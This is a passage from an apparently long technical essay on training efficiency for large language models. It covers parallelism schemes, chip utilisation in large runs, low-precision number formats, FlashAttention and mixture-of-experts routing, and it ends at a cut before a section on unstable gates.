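If the chips also divide the parameters, they have to collect each layer's parameters from one another just before using them in the forward and backward passes, and discard them after each use. In *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) put the traffic at 1.5 times that of ordinary data parallelism. The traffic is higher still if a chip processes its part of the batch in several pieces, because it has to collect the parameters again for each piece.

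Rajbhandari and colleagues could train models of up to 13 billion parameters without splitting the calculation itself. When they also split it, their system trained models of over 100 billion parameters on 400 GPUs at a combined 15 petaFLOP/s (15 × 10^15 FLOP/s), about 30 per cent of the GPUs' peak.

Sharding alone would not have been enough for Llama 3 405B. At two bytes each, the parameters fill 810 gigabytes. Collecting them twice and distributing the gradients once takes about 49 seconds over a typical link between H100 servers, which carries 50 gigabytes per second per chip. Meta used 16,384 chips and batches of up to 16 million tokens, so each chip's share was about 1,000 tokens, or 6 seconds of arithmetic. Communication would have taken eight times as long as the arithmetic. Larger batches would give each chip more arithmetic for the same traffic, but the critical batch size limits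 how large batches can usefully be.

### Splitting the layers

Model parallelism divides the calculation itself. In tensor parallelism, several chips share each layer. Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, found a way to do this with little communication. A feed-forward block multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies the activation function GeLU, and multiplies the result by a second matrix B. To use two chips, they cut A into two sets of columns and B into two sets of rows:

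GeLU(XA)B = GeLU(XA_1)B_1 + GeLU(XA_2)B_2.

Each chip calculates one of the two terms, and a single all-reduce adds them. Splitting A by rows would be worse, because the chips would also have to add their partial results before applying GeLU. Attention is easier to divide, since each chip can take some of the heads. In total, a layer needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

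Shoeybi and colleagues also had every chip repeat small calculations such as normalisation. This slightly increased the number of FLOPs but took less time than exchanging the results between chips.

"Megatron-LM" (2019) reported training a model of 8.3 billion parameters on 512 V100s, with 64 copies of the model each split across eight chips. Each chip ran at 76 per cent of the speed that a single chip had reached with a smaller model. That single chip had achieved 30 per cent of its peak, so utilisation on the full cluster was about 23 per cent. The model lowered the best perplexity on WikiText-103, a standard test text, from 15.8 to 10.8.

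Tensor parallelism needs very fast links because the chips exchange results several times in every layer. In Llama 3 405B, each exchange, called an all-reduce, covers 268 megabytes for a passage of 8,192 tokens. With eight chips per layer, the arithmetic for one layer takes each chip about 49 milliseconds at 400 trillion FLOP/s. The links inside an H100 server carry 450 gigabytes per second in each direction. The layer's four all-reduces take 4 milliseconds over those links, but 38 milliseconds over the links between servers. Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism inside a server.

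### Pipelines and their idle time

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip or group of chips a different set of consecutive layers, called a stage. Each stage sends only its final results to the next, so the links between stages can be slower. But if the whole batch moved through the stages together, only one stage would be working at any moment.

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *GPipe*, cut the batch into M micro-batches that follow one another through K stages. While the second stage processes the first micro-batch, the first stage can start on the second. The last stage still has to wait K − 1 turns for its first micro-batch, and the same happens in reverse in the backward pass. Every stage is therefore idle for a share of the time equal to

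(K − 1)/(M + K − 1).

The table compares this formula with Huang and colleagues' measurements for a 48-layer transformer on eight chips. Speeds are relative to that of two chips with a single micro-batch.

| Micro-batches | Idle share (formula) | Speed (formula) | Speed (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 64% | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| 32 | 18% | 6.6 | 6.3 |

Four micro-batches did better than the formula allows, partly because the chips used some of the waiting time to recompute intermediate results they had not stored. The pipeline also worked without fast links. On ordinary GPU connections, a transformer trained 3.3 times as fast with four times as many stages.

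GPipe's main benefit was that it let larger models fit in memory. Huang and colleagues could fit a transformer of 83.9 billion parameters on 128 processor cores, 298 times the size a single core could hold without GPipe. The largest model they trained for their translation experiments had 6 billion parameters. They reported speed-ups but not utilisation.

The critical batch size also limits pipelines, because the micro-batches are parts of a single batch. Meta trained Llama 3 405B with 16 stages and 128 copies of the model. With 16 million tokens per batch, each copy received only 16 passages per step. If each passage is a micro-batch, the simple schedule leaves the chips idle for 15/31, or 48 per cent, of the time.

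In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) reduced the waiting with an interleaved schedule. Each chip holds several separate groups of layers, so a micro-batch passes through the pipeline several times and the first one reaches the last chip sooner. With i groups per chip, the idle share falls to (K − 1)/(K − 1 + iM). In the example above, eight groups would lower it from 48 to 10 per cent but require about eight times as many transfers. In their tests, interleaving raised the training speed by more than 10 per cent.

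A newer schedule can remove almost all the idle time. In the backward pass, the previous stage needs only the gradient of its outputs to proceed. A chip can send that gradient first and calculate the gradient of its own weights later, when it would otherwise be idle. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, this requires at least 2K − 1 micro-batches and about twice the memory.

All these formulas assume that every stage has equal work. In a four-stage test by Fan and colleagues, the predicted idle share was 4.5 per cent, but the first stage spent 29 per cent of its time on transfers and waiting. The last stage had 20 per cent more work than the average, and the others had to wait for it.

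### Utilisation in large runs

Large runs combine these methods. Meta used 8-way tensor parallelism inside each server, 16 pipeline stages and 128 copies of the model, which makes 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 chips. Each chip handled about 3.2 billion parameters. Averaging their gradients over the 128 copies takes about a quarter of a second on the slower links between servers. A training step takes about 6 seconds, so data parallelism can use those links.

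The table gives utilisation as a share of each chip's 16-bit peak.

| Model | Year | Chips | Utilisation | Total speed (petaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, 8.3 billion parameters | 2019 | 512 V100s | 23% | 15 |
| Megatron-LM, 1 trillion parameters (speed test) | 2021 | 3,072 A100s | 52% | 502 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4s | 46% | 780 |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 16,384 H100s | 41% | 6,600 |
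| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 2,048 H800s | 39% | 790 |
| Nvidia's 2-trillion-parameter model (speed test) | 2026 | 12,288 GB300s | 42% | 13,000 |

These percentages are not fully comparable. The 52 per cent for Megatron-LM in 2021 includes a second forward pass that the chips ran to save memory. Excluding that pass, utilisation was about 39 per cent. The 2019 figure probably also includes such repeated work.

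The 39 per cent figure comes from DeepSeek's later paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), and includes only the attention scores that the mask leaves in place. Including the masked scores raises utilisation to 44 per cent. DeepSeek and Nvidia also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chips' theoretical peak is twice as high, so they used only about 19 and 21 per cent of that peak.

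The links between chips influenced how each developer divided the model. Google's TPUs sit in pods of thousands of chips with fast links throughout, and Google trained PaLM on two pods without pipeline parallelism. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower links because of American export rules. It avoided tensor parallelism and relied on pipeline stages and distributing the model's experts over the chips.

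Recent hardware does not guarantee high utilisation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21 per cent of the 16-bit peak for steady pretraining on Nvidia's B300 chips, or 18 per cent counting the slow steps after restarts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for more than 40 per cent, and warns that scattering a job at random over a 512-GPU cluster can make it take two to three times as long.

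Total speed grew more than 800-fold between the first and last rows of the table, because Nvidia used 24 times as many chips and each did 36 times as much useful arithmetic per second. Utilisation did not fall, but no measure of compute efficiency reflects the growth in total speed.

*MegaScale* (2024) compares ByteDance's training system with the older Megatron-LM on a 175-billion-parameter model, keeping the batch size constant. With Megatron-LM, utilisation fell from 48.7 per cent on 3,072 GPUs to about 41 per cent on 12,288. ByteDance's system reached 55 per cent on 12,288 GPUs, so it did a third more useful computation in the same time. In a separate test of the individual changes, overlapping communication with arithmetic added 6.2 percentage points to utilisation.

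Fan and colleagues compared two of Nvidia's sharding systems. On one model, going from 256 to 1,024 chips reduced the speed per chip by a fifth with the older system and by 2 per cent with the newer one. In the backward pass, the older system waited for all the parameters of a block of layers, while the newer one waited only for those needed in the next multiplication.

### Where data movement would stop larger runs

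Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that utilisation begins to fall noticeably at about 2 × 10^28 FLOPs. Their estimate depends on how finely developers can divide a calculation. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time its memory takes to deliver one byte. To keep the chip busy with 8-bit numbers, the matrices need to be roughly 900 numbers wide and high. Every form of parallelism cuts these matrices into smaller pieces. Data and pipeline parallelism divide the batch, and tensor parallelism divides the weight matrices.

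Larger models have larger matrices, but they also have more layers and need more training steps, both of which must run in sequence. In the simplified version of their model, the largest training run possible without losing utilisation is therefore proportional to (b/L)², where b is the batch size and L is the number of layers. They assumed 100 layers and batches of 4 million tokens.

Faster chips do not necessarily raise the limit. The simulated limit was slightly higher for the older A100, at 3 × 10^28 FLOPs, than for the H100, because arithmetic speed tripled from A100 to H100 servers while network speed between servers only doubled. In an accompanying article, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, Epoch AI expected that developers might reach the limit in about three years.

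Since then, groups of chips with fast links have grown from 8 chips to 72. In the GB300 systems that Fan and colleagues used, each chip exchanges 900 gigabytes per second within its group and 100 with chips outside it. Putting the published speeds of these systems into the simplified formula raises the limit to about 3 × 10^30 FLOPs. This is probably too optimistic, because in the full simulation, connecting all H100s at the speed of the links inside a server raised the limit only to 4 × 10^29.

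Batches have also become larger. Meta's batch of 16 million tokens and Merrill and colleagues' plateau of 17 million are about four times the size Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed. A fourfold larger batch would raise the limit 16-fold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's main scenario lets the batch grow as C^(1/6), where C is training compute, and their optimistic one as C^0.33. The law from Hanlin Zhang and colleagues implies about C^0.24 for balanced runs, roughly halfway between the two.

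Both developments suggest that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's original limit was too low, and electricity may become the tighter constraint. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* calculates that the 1 to 5 gigawatt data centre campuses under discussion for 2030 could support runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOPs. But training at these scales remains untested. Three months of training at the speed of Nvidia's 2026 test would total 10^26 FLOPs, a two-hundredth of the original limit.

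## Memory, number formats and faster attention

Even within a single chip, arithmetic often has to wait for data. An A100 can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, but its main memory delivers at most about 2 trillion bytes per second. The chip stays busy only if it performs at least 156 operations for every byte it moves.

Whether it can do so depends on the calculation. Suppose the chip multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, with each number taking two bytes, and then doubles every number in the result.

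| Operation | FLOPs | Bytes moved | FLOPs per byte | Time for arithmetic | Time for moving data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices | 137 billion | 101 million | 1,365 | 0.44 ms | 0.05 ms |
| Double every number | 17 million | 67 million | 0.25 | under 0.001 ms | 0.03 ms |

The multiplication uses each number thousands of times, so arithmetic takes most of the time. The doubling uses each number only once, so memory access takes most of the time and faster arithmetic would not shorten it. It needs 1/8,192 of the multiplication's FLOPs but takes about 1/13 as long. Memory also limits most other small steps in a transformer, including the softmax and the normalisation layers, as Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) explain in *FlashAttention*.

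Arithmetic speed has continued to grow faster than memory speed. A blog post, *What Happens to FlashAttention When Vera Rubin Ships?*, gives Nvidia's new Rubin chip a memory speed of 22 trillion bytes per second and an arithmetic speed of up to 50,000 trillion FLOP/s on 4-bit numbers. At those speeds, the chip can do about 1,100 operations for every 4-bit number moved, compared with about 310 for every 16-bit number on the A100.

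### Recomputing activations

Memory can also be too small. The backward pass uses activations, which are the intermediate results of the forward pass. Each layer's activations have to stay in memory until the backward pass reaches that layer, so the total grows with the number of layers.

*Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2016) showed how to discard most activations and recompute them later. The method divides n layers into k segments and keeps only the output of each segment. The backward pass reruns the forward pass for one segment at a time. Memory must hold the k segment outputs plus the n/k layers of the current segment, and k + n/k is smallest when k = √n. With 100 layers, the chip stores about 20 layers of activations instead of 100.

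For a residual network with 1,000 layers, this and other memory savings cut the memory for activations from 48 to 7 gigabytes, which fitted on a single graphics card. Training took about 30 per cent longer. The gradients stay the same, so the model's quality doesn't change.

Recomputation adds one forward pass, which raises the compute per token from 6N to 8N FLOPs. Because the loss is the same, the compute-equivalent gain is 6/8, or 0.75. The method is less efficient than ordinary training at every size where both work, but it allows training at sizes where ordinary training runs out of memory.

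The penalty later became much smaller. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, calculated that one transformer layer stores about

s × b × h × (34 + 5as/h) bytes

of activations, where s is the passage length, b the number of passages, h the width and a the number of attention heads. The term 5as/h comes from the attention scores and the steps that use them. For GPT-3 it is 80, more than twice the 34 for everything else. These steps take up a lot of memory but need few FLOPs, so Korthikanti and colleagues recompute only them. The formula gives these values for GPT-3 and a single passage of 2,048 tokens:

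| Recomputed part | Activations in memory | Extra FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 275 GB | 0% |
| Attention scores and the steps that use them | 82 GB | 2.7% |
| Every layer | 5 GB | about 33% |

Korthikanti and colleagues also divided more of the remaining activations among the chips that share a layer. In models with 530 billion and a trillion parameters, the two changes reduced the extra time from recomputation from 36 to 2 per cent. On 2,240 A100s, they raised the 530-billion-parameter model's utilisation from 42.1 to 54.2 per cent. This measure excludes repeated operations, so recomputation counts as wasted chip time rather than as extra training compute.

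### Shorter numbers

A chip stores a floating-point number as a sign, an exponent and a fraction. More exponent bits widen the range of sizes, and more fraction bits give finer steps between neighbouring numbers. Shorter numbers take up less memory, move faster and need smaller multiplication circuits. They save time without changing the number of FLOPs, but rounding can reduce the model's quality.

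| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Matching chips | Peak speed relative to 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | V100 | 1 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | TPUs, A100 | 1 |
| FP8 | 4 or 5 | 3 or 2 | H100 | 2 |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | GB200, GB300 | 4 or 6 |

Until about 2017, developers usually trained with 32-bit numbers. In the 16-bit format FP16, the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10^-8, and many gradients are smaller, so they round to zero. *Mixed Precision Training* (2017) addressed this with loss scaling. The software multiplies the loss by a large constant, which multiplies every gradient by the same constant, and then divides the gradients by that constant before the update. A gradient of 10^-8 would round to zero, but a scale of 65,536 raises it to about 0.0007, which FP16 can represent. In a small example in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), all the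 first layer's gradients rounded to zero without scaling, and 36 per cent still did at a scale of 65,536. They were all nonzero only at a scale of 2^28.

Small weight updates can also be lost to rounding. Just above 1, neighbouring FP16 numbers are about 0.001 apart, so adding 0.0004 to a weight of 1 changes nothing. *Mixed Precision Training* therefore keeps a 32-bit master copy of every weight and updates that copy. In one test, updating 16-bit weights directly made accuracy 80 per cent worse, while using the master copy matched 32-bit training. The extra copy takes memory, but the activations are half as large, so total memory use falls by roughly half.

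The method needed suitable chips. Nvidia's Volta generation introduced Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply FP16 matrices and can add up the products in 32 bits. According to *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022), some models lose accuracy without the 32-bit addition.

Google designed bfloat16 for its TPUs. It has the same range as 32-bit numbers, so developers do not need loss scaling, but its steps are eight times as coarse as FP16's.

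Eight bits are too few to cover the range of values in a whole matrix, so DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale factor when training DeepSeek-V3. It did most of the model's matrix multiplications in 8 bits. The model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them per token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. In DeepSeek's technical report, the losses from 8-bit and 16-bit training differed by less than 0.25 per cent on two smaller models.

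### Pretraining with 4-bit numbers

A 4-bit number can take only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each positive or negative. Nvidia's NVFP4 format divides a matrix into blocks of 16 numbers and stores an 8-bit scale factor for each block. If the largest number in a block is 0.3, the scale factor is about 0.05, which turns 0.3 into 6. Another number in the block, 0.11, becomes 2.2 and rounds to 2, which represents 0.10. But a single outlier can make smaller numbers in its block round to zero. If one number is 3, the scale factor has to be 0.5, so 0.11 becomes 0.22 and rounds to 0.

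*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes how Nvidia dealt with such errors. Before one of the multiplications in the backward pass, a transformation spreads each outlier over several numbers. Nvidia rounds gradients up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct. For example, 2.2 becomes 2 four times out of five and 3 otherwise. The forward and backward passes use the same rounded weights. Nvidia keeps the most sensitive layers in 16 bits, because training diverged when it used 4 bits for every linear layer (the layers that multiply by a weight matrix).

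Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in this way and compared it with an 8-bit run based on DeepSeek's method. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1 per cent higher for most of the run and a little over 1.5 per cent higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 per cent and the 8-bit model 62.62 per cent. The 4-bit model did worse at programming, scoring 56.7 per cent against 59.5, but Nvidia suspects this gap is noise.

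On the illustrative scaling curve used earlier, a gap of 1.5 per cent means that an 8-bit run could match the 4-bit run's loss with a little under half of the FLOPs. Multiplication in 4 bits is two to three times as fast as in 8 bits, so the higher loss would cancel most or all of the advantage. Nvidia also kept 16 per cent of the linear layers in 16 bits, which reduces the speed-up further. If all the linear layers are the same size, a GB300 would run them 3.3 times as fast as it would entirely in 16 bits, rather than 6 times. Nvidia found that switching to 16 bits towards the end of training narrows the loss gap.

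Later results look better. In 2026, Nvidia used 4-bit pretraining for two released models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes one with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them used per token, trained on 25 trillion tokens. For the other, Nvidia copied the model at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each copy in 16 bits for another 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit loss was on average less than 0.4 per cent higher than the 16-bit loss, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). On the illustrative curve, a gap of 0.3 per cent at 10^24 FLOPs corresponds to about 15 per cent of the compute, far less than the gain in speed.

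But the copies started from a model that had already trained in 4 bits. A model trained in 16 bits from the beginning might be further ahead. There is also little independent evidence at this size. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares several recipes, but only on medium-sized models.

### FlashAttention

The usual way to calculate attention moves a lot of data. The chip multiplies queries by keys, writes the full matrix of scores to main memory, reads it back for the softmax, writes the resulting weights, and reads those back to multiply them by the values. For a 1,024-token passage, each head has about a million scores. With 16 heads and a batch of 64 passages, each layer has about a billion scores, which take up 2.1 gigabytes.

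An A100 also has 192 kilobytes of fast memory next to each of its 108 processing units. Together these small memories are about ten times as fast as main memory. FlashAttention splits the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit in this fast memory, a technique called tiling. The chip calculates the scores for one block, uses them immediately and discards them, so the full matrix of scores never reaches main memory.

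The difficulty is the softmax, which divides by a sum over all the scores in a row. FlashAttention builds up this sum as it goes. For each query it keeps the largest score so far, m, a running sum ℓ and a running total of weighted values o. When the next score s arrives with its value v, the new maximum is m′ = max(m, s), and the other two become

ℓ′ = e^(m−m′) × ℓ + e^(s−m′)

o′ = e^(m−m′) × o + e^(s−m′) × v.

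The factor e^(m−m′) rescales the old totals to the new maximum, and the final output is o/ℓ. Suppose the scores are 1, 2 and 3 and the values are 10, 20 and 30. After two scores, ℓ is 1.37 and o is 23.7. After the third, ℓ is 1.50 and o is 38.7, so o/ℓ is 25.8. Ordinary softmax gives the values weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, which produce the same weighted average. The result is exact apart from rounding, because the method changes only the order of the calculation.

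In the backward pass, FlashAttention recalculates the scores instead of storing them, and its memory use grows in proportion to the passage length rather than its square. On a medium-sized GPT-2, it needed 13 per cent more FLOPs than standard attention but moved 4.4 gigabytes of data instead of 40.3 and took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. As with activation recomputation, the compute-equivalent gain is slightly below 1, but here the extra arithmetic saves time as well as memory.

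How much FlashAttention shortens a training run depends on the software it replaces. Dao and colleagues used it to train a small GPT-2 in 2.7 days on eight A100s. The same run took 9.5 days with a popular Hugging Face library and 4.7 days with Nvidia's Megatron-LM, and all three models had a perplexity of 18.2. They also trained BERT on passages of 512 tokens, which took only 13 per cent less time than Nvidia's record.

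FlashAttention speeds up training more when passages are longer. According to *FlashAttention-2* (2023), a 2.7-billion-parameter model with passages of 8,000 tokens trained at 80 trillion FLOP/s per A100 without FlashAttention, 175 trillion with the first version and 225 trillion with the second. The last figure is 72 per cent utilisation, but it counts attention scores that the mask removes. Without them, utilisation would be about 60 per cent.

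Each new generation of chips has required new software. FlashAttention-2 reached only 35 per cent of the H100's peak. Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024) more than doubled that share in *FlashAttention-3* by overlapping the softmax with the matrix multiplications and with data movement. The table gives the highest speeds for attention alone, using 16-bit numbers.

| Version | Chip | Speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Share of peak |
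|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2 | A100 | 230 | 73% |
| FlashAttention-2 | H100 | 335 | about 35% |
| FlashAttention-3 | H100 | 740 | 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 | B200 | 1,613 | 71% |

The latest numbered version, *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, March 2026), addresses a new bottleneck. Nvidia's B200 multiplies matrices more than twice as fast as the H100, but its circuits for exponentials, which the softmax needs, are no faster per clock cycle. For a block of 128 queries and 128 keys, the exponentials now take as long as the multiplications, 1,024 clock cycles each. FlashAttention-4 therefore calculates 10 to 25 per cent of the exponentials on other arithmetic units, using a polynomial whose error is far smaller than the rounding error of bfloat16. It also rescales the running totals only when the maximum has risen a lot. FlashAttention-4 is up to 1.3 times as fast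 as Nvidia's own library.

Further gains on the same chip look modest. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes an implementation that was 7.3 per cent faster than FlashAttention-4 on average, but 1.5 per cent slower in the forward pass with a mask, which language models use. Lower-precision formats may offer more. Nvidia's 4-bit recipe leaves attention in higher precision, while *FLAMIA* (2026) provides 8-bit and 4-bit attention for training.

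### Longer contexts

FlashAttention still compares every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of a passage quadruples the arithmetic for attention. By the n/(12d) rule, a model of GPT-3's width would need the following:

| Passage length (tokens) | Compute added by attention | Score matrix of one head, if stored |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1% | 8 MB |
| 32,768 | 22% | 2.1 GB |
| 131,072 | 89% | 34 GB |
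| 1,048,576 | 711% | 2,200 GB |

Without tiling, the score matrices would fill a chip's memory long before FLOPs became the limit. Dao and colleagues tested FlashAttention on Path-X, in which a model reads an image as a passage of 16,384 pixels and must decide whether a path connects two points. Earlier transformers had run out of memory or done no better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but one with FlashAttention scored 61.4 per cent. Longer passages can also improve ordinary predictions. Training a small GPT-2 on 4,096-token passages with FlashAttention took less time than training it on 1,024-token passages with Megatron-LM, and gave a perplexity of 17.5 rather than 18.2.

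Developers avoid much of attention's quadratic computation by pretraining mostly on short passages and extending the model to long ones near the end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* mentions YaRN, which adapts the attention of a model trained on short passages so that the model needs much less training on long ones.

Sparse attention skips most of the comparisons, which saves FLOPs and time but may miss something relevant. Dao and colleagues found that many approximate methods needed fewer FLOPs yet ran no faster, because they ignored the time taken to move data. Their own sparse version skips whole blocks, and its running time falls in proportion to the share skipped. It scored 63.1 per cent on a larger version of the path test, with sequences of 65,536 pixels. PyTorch, a widely used software library, can now run block-sparse attention through FlashAttention-4 in both the forward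 and backward passes. In DeepSeek-V3.2, from 2025, a small extra network selects 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one. In a passage of 131,072 tokens, that is one thirty-second of the average number available. The selecting network still processes every pair, but with much less arithmetic.

Latent attention saves memory when a trained model generates text. Multi-query attention had already reduced the stored keys and values, but with some loss of quality. Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 uses latent attention and stores one compressed list of 576 numbers per token and layer, which contains the information for all 128 heads.

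| Design | Memory per token | Memory for 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values, GPT-3's dimensions | 4.7 MB | 618 GB |
| Grouped-query attention, Llama 3 405B | 516 KB | 68 GB |
| Latent attention, DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 9 GB |

Byrnes thinks grouped-query and latent attention recovered most of the quality that multi-query attention had lost. Like multi-query attention, they do little for pretraining. They matter more for reinforcement learning and serving customers, because a model generates a lot of text in both.

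Another option is to use fewer attention layers. Nemotron 3 Super combines attention with Mamba-2 layers, whose memory does not grow with the length of the text, and supports contexts of up to a million tokens, according to the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026). Supporting a context that long does not mean the model uses all of it well.

### Hardware or software progress?

A faster number format needs both a chip with the right circuits and a training method that tolerates the rounding. Byrnes would count the gain as hardware progress. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he argues that an outsider sees a company switch to chips with a higher peak speed per dollar, so also counting the supporting software as algorithmic progress would count the same gain twice.

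Pretraining in 4 bits also requires a suitable training method and software adapted to each new chip. In Nvidia's experiments, training diverged when every linear layer used 4 bits, so without such a method the 4-bit circuits would have been of little use for pretraining. When Together AI ran its matrix multiplication programs for the B200 unchanged on Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system, they reached only 42 per cent of the possible speed in 4 bits and 44 per cent in 8 bits. The training method would not speed up arithmetic on an H100, which has no 4-bit circuits.

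These facts do not show how to divide the credit between the faster hardware and the training method, since removing either one removes nearly the whole gain. A forecaster can still account for the gain consistently by counting the higher peak speed as hardware, better programs as utilisation, and any increase in loss as lower compute efficiency. The training method then appears only as a small drop in compute efficiency, even though it made the faster arithmetic usable.

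The gain is also limited because, as Byrnes points out, a number cannot have fewer than one bit. Going from 16 to 4 bits took two halvings, and at most two more are possible.

Shorter number formats also make training compute harder to compare across years. A FLOP count treats a 4-bit multiplication and a 16-bit one as equal, although the 4-bit one is less precise and needs a much smaller circuit. If developers move their largest runs from 16 to 4 bits, recorded training compute could grow severalfold with the same number of chips and training time.

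## Mixture-of-experts models

A dense transformer uses all its parameters for every token, so doubling the parameter count doubles the FLOPs per token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, but uses only a few for each token. Patel and Han list this design among the inventions that made more compute usable, while researchers who have measured it usually report a gain in compute efficiency.

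### How routing works

The feed-forward block in each transformer layer processes tokens separately and holds most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces it with n feed-forward networks and a small weight matrix called the gate or router. For each token x:

1. The gate calculates one score per expert.
2. It keeps the k highest scores and discards the rest.
3. A softmax turns the remaining scores into weights G_i(x).
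4. The k chosen experts process the token, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs: y = Σ G_i(x) × E_i(x).

If the gate scores four experts 2, 1, 0 and −1 and k is 2, the first two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27 and the other two are not run. Ordinary training can train the gate because these weights have gradients, even though the choice of experts does not.

*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the dimensions of Ling-mini-beta, a test model from the Chinese company Ant Group. Each expert has three matrices of 2,048 × 384 weights, or 2.36 million parameters in total. A layer has 384 experts to choose from and one shared expert that processes every token. The gate picks 12 of the 384 for each token, so each token uses 13 experts, including the shared one. The published sizes fit a model with experts in 19 of its 20 layers.

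| Part | Total parameters | Used per token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 17.26 billion | 0.58 billion |
| Attention, gates and one dense layer | 0.26 billion | 0.26 billion |
| Whole model | 17.5 billion | 0.84 billion |

Training a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters can take about 5 billion FLOPs per token, compared with 105 billion for a dense model of the same size. But the chips have to store all the experts. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state takes up 280 gigabytes, about 20 times as much as for a dense model with the same FLOPs per token.

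### From LSTMs to translation and T5

The mixture-of-experts idea dates from 1991. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) placed a layer of up to thousands of experts between two LSTM layers and built models with up to 137 billion parameters. One of their smaller models, with 4.3 billion parameters, slightly beat the best earlier result on a benchmark of news text while using a seventeenth of the arithmetic per token, not counting the vocabulary layer. Training it took about an eighth of the GPU-hours (240 instead of 1,888), a smaller saving than in arithmetic.

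*GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) added experts to a transformer that translates 100 languages into English. The largest model had 600 billion parameters and trained in four days on 2,048 TPU cores. A dense model with 2.3 billion parameters took six weeks on as many cores and translated worse, with a BLEU score of 36.9 against 44.3. The larger model used about a tenth of the chip time, but not necessarily a tenth of the FLOPs, because the dense run reached only about 3 per cent of the chips' peak 16-bit throughput by the 6ND formula.

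*Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) simplified the design by sending each token to a single expert. Earlier researchers had thought the gate needed to compare at least two experts to learn. One of the paper's models had 128 experts per layer and used the same FLOPs per token as T5-Base, a dense model from Google. On the same chips, it processed 1,000 examples per second, while T5-Base processed 1,600. The 128-expert model still reached a loss of 1.50 in 63 hours, while the larger dense model T5-Large took 131 hours. Fedus and colleagues also trained models with up to a trillion parameters.

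### Uneven load

Without correction, a gate tends to select the same few experts. Shazeer and colleagues observed that this imbalance reinforces itself, because the favoured experts train faster and the gate then selects them even more often. The other experts learn little, and their chips sit idle while the overloaded chips finish.

One remedy for uneven routing is to limit how many tokens each expert accepts. With 1,000 tokens, 10 experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert takes at most 125 tokens. If the gate assigns 200 to one expert, 75 of them skip it and continue through the residual connection. A higher limit lets fewer tokens skip their expert but wastes memory and computation on unused slots.

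A second remedy is an extra term in the loss. Fedus and colleagues used

0.01 × n × Σ f_i × P_i,

where f_i is the share of tokens that go to expert i and P_i is the average probability the gate gives to that expert. With an even load the term is 0.01. If one of 128 experts received every token with certainty, it would be 1.28. With this term, typically fewer than 1 per cent of tokens exceeded the limit.

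A strong balancing term can interfere with learning to predict text, so DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on a different method. The training software adds a small bias to each expert's score when choosing experts. It lowers the bias for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

### Traffic and small batches

The experts of a large model do not fit on one chip, so developers spread them over many chips and send each token to the chips that hold its experts. Each expert also processes only part of the batch. In Ling-mini-beta, it processes one token in 32 on average, which may be too few for efficient matrix multiplication. Shazeer and colleagues solved this by keeping one copy of each expert and sending it tokens from every chip's part of the batch, so with d chips, each expert gets d times as many tokens.

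Sending tokens between chips can take longer than the experts' arithmetic. Ling-mini-beta represents each token as a list of 2,048 numbers, which takes up 4 kilobytes. Sending this list to 12 experts on other chips and returning the results moves 98 kilobytes per layer in the forward pass. At the 50 gigabytes per second available between H100 servers, this takes about 2 microseconds per token, while the experts' arithmetic takes 0.14 microseconds at 400 trillion FLOP/s. Larger experts would do more arithmetic for each number sent, but several smaller experts often give a lower loss than one large one. DeepSeek-V3 reduces the traffic by limiting each token to experts on at most four servers.

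### Unstable gates

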